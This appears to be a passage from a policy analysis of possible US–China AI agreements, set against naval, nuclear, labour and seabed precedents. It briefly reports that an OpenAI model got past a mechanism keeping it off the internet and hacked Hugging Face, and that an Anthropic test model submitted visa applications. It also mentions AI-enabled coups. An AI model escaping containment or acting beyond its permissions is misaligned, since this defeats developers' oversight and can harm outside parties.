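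The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a harder case for McGuire. It limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons each of battleships and battlecruisers and Japan to 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy accepted lower limits. Japan had asked for 70% of the American figure, but American codebreakers had read its diplomats' instructions and knew it would settle for 60%. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made Japan safer in its own waters.

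McGuire's rule covers only bilateral agreements, and the Washington Naval Treaty had five parties. Japan's chief negotiator also believed that his country could not afford to outbuild the United States, so Japan partly fits the description of a state that had given up. Britain doesn't fit it, since it had the world's leading navy, but it accepted equality with the United States because it could not afford another race. A leader may therefore give up its lead if it expects to lose it anyway. Private shipyards also lost work when Britain cancelled four battlecruisers it had already ordered from them.

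The Washington Naval Treaty did not last, partly because many Japanese officers resented the ratio that kept their fleet smaller than the American and British fleets. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits ended two years later. An AI agreement that fixed China in second place might be just as fragile, and a developer that cheated could do damage much faster than a navy could build battleships.

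It is also unclear what equality would mean for AI. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that having about nine times as much AI compute as China gives the United States a bigger advantage than its lead of a few months in research. MIRI's draft would apply the same training limits to both countries but would not equalise their chips. China could keep using its existing models, but the United States could run far more copies of better ones. Chinese negotiators could therefore reasonably dispute an American claim that the limits were equal.

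### Should the United States widen its lead first?

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the American and Chinese presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, McGuire argues that the United States should convince China that it cannot catch up, so that China asks for a deal before the terms get worse. Washington would close the loopholes that let Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle American chips, which McGuire estimates could extend the American lead from eight months to between 18 and 24 months. China would then value even modest limits on American AI, and would be more likely to obey an agreement because it would fear that superior American models would expose any cheating.

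McGuire doubts, from first-hand experience, that China would negotiate seriously now. According to McGuire, the Americans sent technical experts to the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and they think concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. China is therefore unlikely to make concessions like Gorbachev's.

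The early nuclear age gives reason to doubt this strategy. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan while the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and tested its own bomb in 1949. The huge American lead made Stalin want to catch up, and China could react the same way. McGuire could answer that Stalin never believed the race was lost. But it would be hard to persuade China that it has lost the race while it is less than a year behind and learning to make its own chips.

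The United States might also lose interest in a treaty once it was two years ahead. McGuire expects it to accept only modest limits at that point, and its companies would have even more to lose. If loss of control is as close as leading developers warn, an agreement could be most needed during the two years spent building that lead.

The Arms Control Association's *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* examines a similar argument about nuclear weapons, that American economic strength should push rivals to negotiate. It calls the argument flawed, partly because American voters might not pay for a larger arsenal. McGuire's plan does not face quite the same problem, because private investors pay for most AI development. But the plan requires American companies to give up Chinese customers, and the chip approvals suggest that the government has not been willing to insist on that.

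Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, has a similar view of Beijing but wants the United States to threaten to restrict trade until China accepts limits that bind both countries. Salib argues that China will not agree to stay permanently in second place. Trade threats would not require a two-year lead, but China can make threats too, and its controls on rare earths have already changed American policy.

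Others think the United States has room to slow down now. Ben Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, compares the fear of a Chinese victory to many Americans' mistaken belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles. Parrack argues that the United States could keep its advantage at a slower pace because its extra compute lets it run more AI researchers and experiments at once, as well as more AI workers in its economy and armed forces.

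Private ownership complicates this calculation, because China might pool its chips in one project while American chips stay divided among competitors. If the US had nine times as much compute as China, split evenly among five companies, each company would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project using all of China's compute. To slow down safely, the US government might then have to make its companies work together, which the companies would probably dislike as much as the slowdown.

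A third group would settle for smaller agreements. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, argues that the two countries are not ready for a full treaty, but also opposes waiting until China is desperate. Former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo (2026), in *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI*, wants the United States to outcompete China on the technology while working with it on the risks. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* criticises McGuire for treating talks about risk as arms control negotiations. Governments have so far taken this smaller-scale approach.

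### What have governments agreed so far?

| Initiative | Does it limit AI? | Can anyone verify it? | What does it ask of developers? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 AI Prosperity Compact | No | No checks | Nothing on safety | Announced in September |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | No | No checks | Nothing directly | Agreed in September |
| US–China understanding on military AI | Yes, in principle | No method announced | Nothing directly | Described by a US official in November |
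| Manchester Compact | No cap on training or chips | Independent experts would check developers | Openness about risks, quick reports of incidents | British proposal for 2027 |

*The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) is the least relevant of these. It comes from the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and Russia, and is a short pledge to invest in training workers "on a voluntary basis". The published text has a blank for the name of whoever makes the pledge.

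The Carolina Principles, which all G20 members backed at the same meeting, matter more for a treaty. They favour existing regulators over new ones, and rules about demonstrated harms over rules about hypothetical risks. A ban on superintelligence would conflict with the second preference, because nobody can demonstrate the harm before superintelligence exists. TechRepublic attributes China's support more to tactics than to conviction, and the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen made clear that Europe still had concerns. But both signed, which suggests that the United States is not alone in wanting to avoid burdening AI companies.

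AI talks between the United States and China in Geneva in 2024 led to a pledge that November by Presidents Biden and Xi to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) call the results modest and name growing rivalry between the two countries' AI industries as an obstacle to further progress.

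The two governments resumed talks in September 2026, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. That setting could cause trouble, because it makes it easy for China to ask for chips in return for cooperating on safety.

Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese announcement referred only to "artificial intelligence" but gave the same month for the next round (Xinhua, 2026, *Urgent*).

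It is not clear that the November round took place. In a speech that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had been established but described the incident channel as still being set up, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from a Russian state outlet. Trump and Xi then discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government appears to have announced a working session of officials and experts, separate from the presidents' conversation.

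If Bessent's account is accurate, the Shenzhen understanding goes beyond the 2024 pledge. McGuire had predicted that the two countries would probably agree to restrict military AI only in nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the new promise will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). "Involved" could mean that an officer studies each target or approves a hundred at once, and an outsider could not easily tell which.

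### Building confidence without arms control

Erica Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the dialogue and incident channel agreed in September are confidence-building measures, not arms control. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and understand each other, so that an accident or misunderstanding is less likely to escalate. The September measures would not restrain AI development in either country or change the balance between them, and they include no verification or enforcement.

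This counts against seeing the dialogue as the start of a treaty like MIRI's. It also explains why the two governments could agree so quickly, since the measures require nothing of their companies. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, nine years before they limited any missiles.

Confidence-building measures can lead to stronger agreements. In 1975, in Helsinki, 35 countries, including the two superpowers, agreed to give notice of large military exercises in Europe voluntarily. It took 11 years and a change of Soviet leader before they agreed, in Stockholm in 1986, to make notice compulsory and let one another inspect exercises at short notice, which the Soviet Union had long resisted. The INF Treaty, with much more intrusive inspections, followed a year later.

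Even a channel for governments to warn each other about AI incidents would depend on companies reporting them. The US government can warn China about a dangerous failure at OpenAI only if it learns about the failure in time. California's 2025 law already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a channel between governments would work better with a national rule. With such a rule, a promise to a rival government would for the first time change, in a small way, what an AI company has to do at home.

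Britain wants to make incident reporting part of a wider agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact's central principle is that humans must always keep control of AI. Developers would have to be open about risks, and independent experts would check how developers manage those risks. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is to publish draft international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

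The Compact comes closer than the other initiatives to placing demands on private developers, but its checks would apply to companies rather than governments. Burnham's announcement does not say how one government would verify that another was making its companies comply, what would happen if that government failed to do so, or whether the Compact would be legally binding.

Burnham's harder problem is winning political support from other governments. The Manchester Compact addresses what AI might do if people lose control of it, but less than three months before he proposed it, every G20 member had backed rules that focus on harms already demonstrated. Britain would have to change the minds of those same governments, including an American administration that promoted the Carolina Principles and counted them as a diplomatic victory. The developers' warnings may help, since a government that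 wants to protect its AI companies will find it harder to dismiss a danger those companies say is real.

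## Could companies sign the agreement, or governments take over the work?

A treaty between states applies to OpenAI or Alibaba only if the US or Chinese government acts on it, and neither government has yet promised the other to restrain its companies. To get around this, some proposals would have companies make the promises themselves. Others would have governments take over the most dangerous AI work, so that they would be limiting something they own, as they did with missiles. The tests for both kinds of proposal are whom they bind, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach.

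### The case for including companies

The best-known case for including companies is *The AI Power Paradox*, a 2023 Foreign Affairs essay by Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman. Suleyman co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, was running a start-up when the essay appeared, and now heads Microsoft's AI business. They concede that companies lack the legitimacy of a government, but argue that governments cannot write workable rules for AI without the companies that control it.

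This is a better argument for consulting companies than for letting them sign. One of the essay's own proposals is for the United States and China to negotiate limits on AI, with checks on chips and data centres, which is ordinary arms control between governments. Including companies in the negotiations also does not settle what a company would owe to a foreign government, or who could enforce its commitments.

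### The White House accord

American companies have since signed an agreement, but only with their own president. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord is therefore unrelated to MIRI's proposed ban.

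The accord says frontier developers should set up four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino (2026) sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) during training and use. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and stop models from breaking into other systems.
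2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

None of this limits how much computing a company uses or how powerful its models become. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several of the practices were already in place. They do not always work. The OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face first got past a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet.

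Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord creates no legal duties, though it says it may make sense to turn the four steps into law over time. It also states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (Free Press Journal, 2026, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*). The Outer Space Treaty instead makes the state answer to other states for what its companies do.

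The accord gives China nothing it could rely on. On the day of the signing, Trump said of cooperation with Beijing, "Why would I want to do anything?" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

The checks in the White House accord are also weak. Each company hires its own auditor, and the audit reports go to its own board. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but after the Enron scandal Congress set up a regulator to inspect the auditors of public companies and punish bad ones, and the accord has no equivalent.

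The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a board review by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

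A government task force called the Super Intelligence Force oversees all this. Its leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. In October the leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The first case before them was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force has until about mid-February to decide how the government should handle AI.

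A company that broke the accord might still get into legal trouble. The FTC can act against businesses that deceive their customers, and has used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. It could try the same argument against a developer that advertised an audit but never had one. Companies also know from the export-control letter Anthropic received in June that the government can hurt them in other ways. Both threats depend on an administration that wants to use them, and Trump promised on the day of the signing not to limit AI development.

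### What became of the Seoul commitments?

Companies made bolder promises in 2024, when 16 of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain. Four more joined later. The signatories included Microsoft, Amazon, France's Mistral and three Chinese companies. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to say what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level.

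These promises had some effect. Only three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had published such policies before the summit, and METR counted 12 in 2025. But those were 12 of the 20 signatories, and none of them was Chinese. xAI published a draft just before the Paris summit and said it would revise it within three months, but the revision took six.

The frameworks that did appear were weak. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored them against 65 criteria, drawn partly from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies can also rewrite their own frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its policy so that it could relax some safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable ones.

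Nobody had the job of deciding whether a company had broken its commitments. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating them by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without full safety information. Google replied that it was keeping its promises, and the matter ended there.

A list of signatories also goes out of date. DeepSeek did not sign the commitments that companies made in Seoul, and eight months later it released R1, the model that convinced many Americans that China was catching up. A treaty that bound China would have covered DeepSeek and any Chinese company founded later.

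### What can one company do alone?

A company can restrain itself without promising anything to anyone. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long, compute-intensive first stage of training. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

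This is evidence against the idea that commercial developers will slow down only if a government makes them. OpenAI has made similar claims. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that pacing its progress "includes sometimes not training a model", according to Rugaber and colleagues.

However, one company's delay does little to slow the field. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. On that estimate, each week Anthropic waits postpones them by about ten hours. The figure depends on a forecasting model and could easily be wrong by a large factor, but the effect should be small because competitors can keep training and Anthropic is continuing its own smaller-scale research. The delay may still be worthwhile for Anthropic because it might make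 the company's next model safer. Anthropic doesn't need outside approval to resume training, and it would break no agreement by doing so early.

A joint pause by all the leading developers should achieve much more, but American companies could end up in court for agreeing to one. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to hold back better products might count as one. Informal approval from the White House would not necessarily protect them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol argued that federal officials had known and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that tacit approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised it. Developers who want everyone to slow down together may therefore need legislation, and a treaty could give Congress a reason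 to pass it.

### Companies as members

The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, gives business a vote. Each of its 187 member states sends four delegates to the annual conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Each delegate votes independently, and a new labour convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If everyone votes, employers hold a quarter of the votes. They cannot block a convention alone, but they can if more than a sixth of the government delegates join them.

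Employers help write International Labour Organization (ILO) conventions, but like the Chemical Weapons Convention, these bind only the states that ratify them. If a government fails to apply one, employers' and workers' organisations can file a complaint against it with the ILO.

An AI agency could copy this arrangement. It would learn a lot from developers, who would find it harder to dismiss rules they had voted on. But voting members can also obstruct the agency's work. In 2012, during a dispute about the right to strike, the ILO's employers refused to agree on a list of serious cases for the annual review, and the conference examined none that year. The risk would be greater in AI because a handful of companies would hold the industry's votes, whereas the employers' votes at the ILO represent businesses of every kind.

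Deep-sea mining rules bind companies more directly. A company that wants to explore the international seabed needs a sponsoring state, but it also signs a contract with the International Seabed Authority, set up under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The Authority can inspect the company's work and fine it or cancel the contract for serious violations. Either side can take a dispute to an international tribunal. An international AI agency that controlled chip sales could likewise require every large buyer to sign a contract, so that companies would owe duties directly to the agency.

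Such contracts work only to the extent that the agency controls what the company wants. In April 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries held contracts with the Authority, applied for mining permission from the United States, which has never joined the convention. An AI developer could likewise turn to a country outside the treaty if that country had enough chips to offer.

### The 1946 plan for international ownership

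The idea of taking dangerous work away from both companies and governments dates from the start of nuclear arms control. In early 1946 the US State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, how to stop other countries from building atomic bombs. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, chaired the committee's board of consultants. The other four members of the board were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and executives from General Electric, Monsanto and a telephone company.

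The Acheson–Lilienthal report rejected a simple ban backed by inspectors. It argued that if nations could still run plants that made bomb material for peaceful purposes, they would compete with one another, and inspectors would have to guess what each nation intended. It also questioned whether good scientists would want careers as policemen, and said that inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind the people they were watching. AI inspectorates face the same problem of recruiting experts and keeping their knowledge current.

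They proposed dividing nuclear work into "dangerous" and "safe" activities. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or control the dangerous ones, such as uranium mines, enrichment plants and reactors that made large amounts of plutonium. Countries and companies could do the rest, including medical research, under licence. Any enrichment plant outside the Authority would be a violation in itself, so nobody would have to prove what its owner wanted it for. MIRI's draft similarly treats any unauthorised training run above its limits as an attempt at superintelligence.

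The report's plan relied on warning rather than punishment. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries. If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would know at once and would have plants of their own, while the seizing country would still have to make its bombs.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch kept international ownership but added penalties, and insisted that no country should be able to veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries ban the bomb and destroy all existing ones within three months, and only then discuss controls. Moscow also refused to give up its veto. It objected to foreigners owning and inspecting parts of its economy through an agency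 in which the United States and its allies would have a majority.

At the end of December a UN commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further without Soviet consent. Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, so better terms might not have persuaded him. The order of steps in Baruch's plan gave him an easy reason to refuse, since the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspection while the United States still had the only bombs.

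Private business had little to do with governments' failure to agree on nuclear control. The American government already owned the country's bomb plants, and the Soviet state owned all Soviet industry. The main private assets involved were mines, such as the rich uranium mine that a Belgian company owned in the Congo. Taking AI away from companies would therefore not solve the problems of sequence, vetoes and distrust.

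### A national AI project

Most recent proposals for a government AI project aim to win the AI race rather than limit it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would eventually run the effort to build superintelligence, because no start-up could protect it from foreign spies. Later that year the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

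A national project would bring AI closer to nuclear arms control. A president could order a training run stopped, and could not excuse a violation by telling Beijing that a company had deceived the government. These advantages would hold only if the project replaced the private developers. If OpenAI and Google kept developing AI alongside it, a treaty would still have to cover them through domestic laws and licences.

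Taking over the companies would be expensive, because the US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for private property it takes. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in September, and that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to more than $2 trillion. At those prices the two companies would cost about $3.4 trillion, roughly half of what the federal government spends in a year, though their value would fall if a treaty stopped them from building better models. The president would probably also need Congress to authorise the takeover. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him give them back because no law had authorised the seizure. The government could spend less by owning only the largest data centres and hiring companies to run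 them, as it did with its plutonium reactors at Hanford.

Verification would probably get harder, because a government can hide a project and keep its staff quiet more easily than a company can. China might also see an American project as a bid for dominance and start its own, the danger Katzke and Futerman describe in *The Manhattan Trap*.

A single project would also concentrate power. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a research group in Oxford, tentatively concludes that merging the Western developers would not make the world safer. It argues that the effects on security and on the race with China could go either way, but that a merger would remove competitors that now limit one another's power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar add that leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI systems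 loyal to one person could remove this check. Scher and colleagues warn that private ownership carries a similar risk. Public ownership helps only if courts, legislators and several agencies can see what the project is doing, which secrecy makes harder.

### One project for the world

An international project could reduce both the rivalry and the concentration of power. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would forbid all other such work and share the benefits, while private companies could still build narrow systems. The paper leaves aside whether governments would agree and what rules would enforce the ban. Those rules would again be national laws against private developers, so governments would still have to regulate companies even if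 advanced AI were entirely under international ownership.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) draws on Intelsat, which the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run a global network of communications satellites. The Communications Satellite Corporation, a private company that Congress had chartered in 1962, held the American share, which was initially 61%. Two permanent agreements opened for signature in 1971. Governments signed one, and each government or its chosen telecommunications operator signed the other. An AI project could use the same two-part arrangement, with governments owing duties to one another and companies owing duties to the project.

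American leadership made Intelsat easier to start and less attractive to rivals. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own network, Intersputnik. The two networks could coexist, but a second superintelligence project would defeat the purpose of the first.

AI also lacks the delay that the Acheson–Lilienthal plan depended on. A country that seized an enrichment plant would still have had to produce uranium and build a bomb, whereas one that seized a data centre might get a finished model the same day and could copy it within hours. An AI consortium could split each model between sites in several countries so that no member held all of it, but this would slow training and would not protect the methods its scientists knew.

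### Which option would hold a company to its promise?

| Option | Who is bound | Who checks | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six American companies, morally | Auditors they hire and their own boards | A warning, or action under older laws |
| Seoul commitments | 20 companies, morally | Outsiders who read what companies publish | Criticism |
| One company's pause | Nobody | The company | It can change its mind |
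| Membership like the ILO's | States that ratify | An international body | A complaint against the state |
| Contracts like the Seabed Authority's | Companies that sign | An international agency | Fines or loss of the contract |
| National project | The state, if it joins a treaty | Rival governments, if it lets them in | The remedies between states |
| One international project | Member states and the project | Its multinational staff | Other members must act |

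Contracts with an international agency do best on these tests, but they need a treaty behind them because only governments could give the agency control over chips and stop developers from going elsewhere. The contracts could then make a developer that broke the rules answer directly to the agency, even if its own government were slow to act. MIRI's draft lacks this direct accountability.

If a government took over AI development, a treaty would bind the developer directly, but the government would be checking its own project. That would weaken verification, which is already the weaker part of an AI treaty. Governments would do better to leave development in private hands under strict licensing, because staff can resign, competitors can complain and the regulator has no project of its own to protect.
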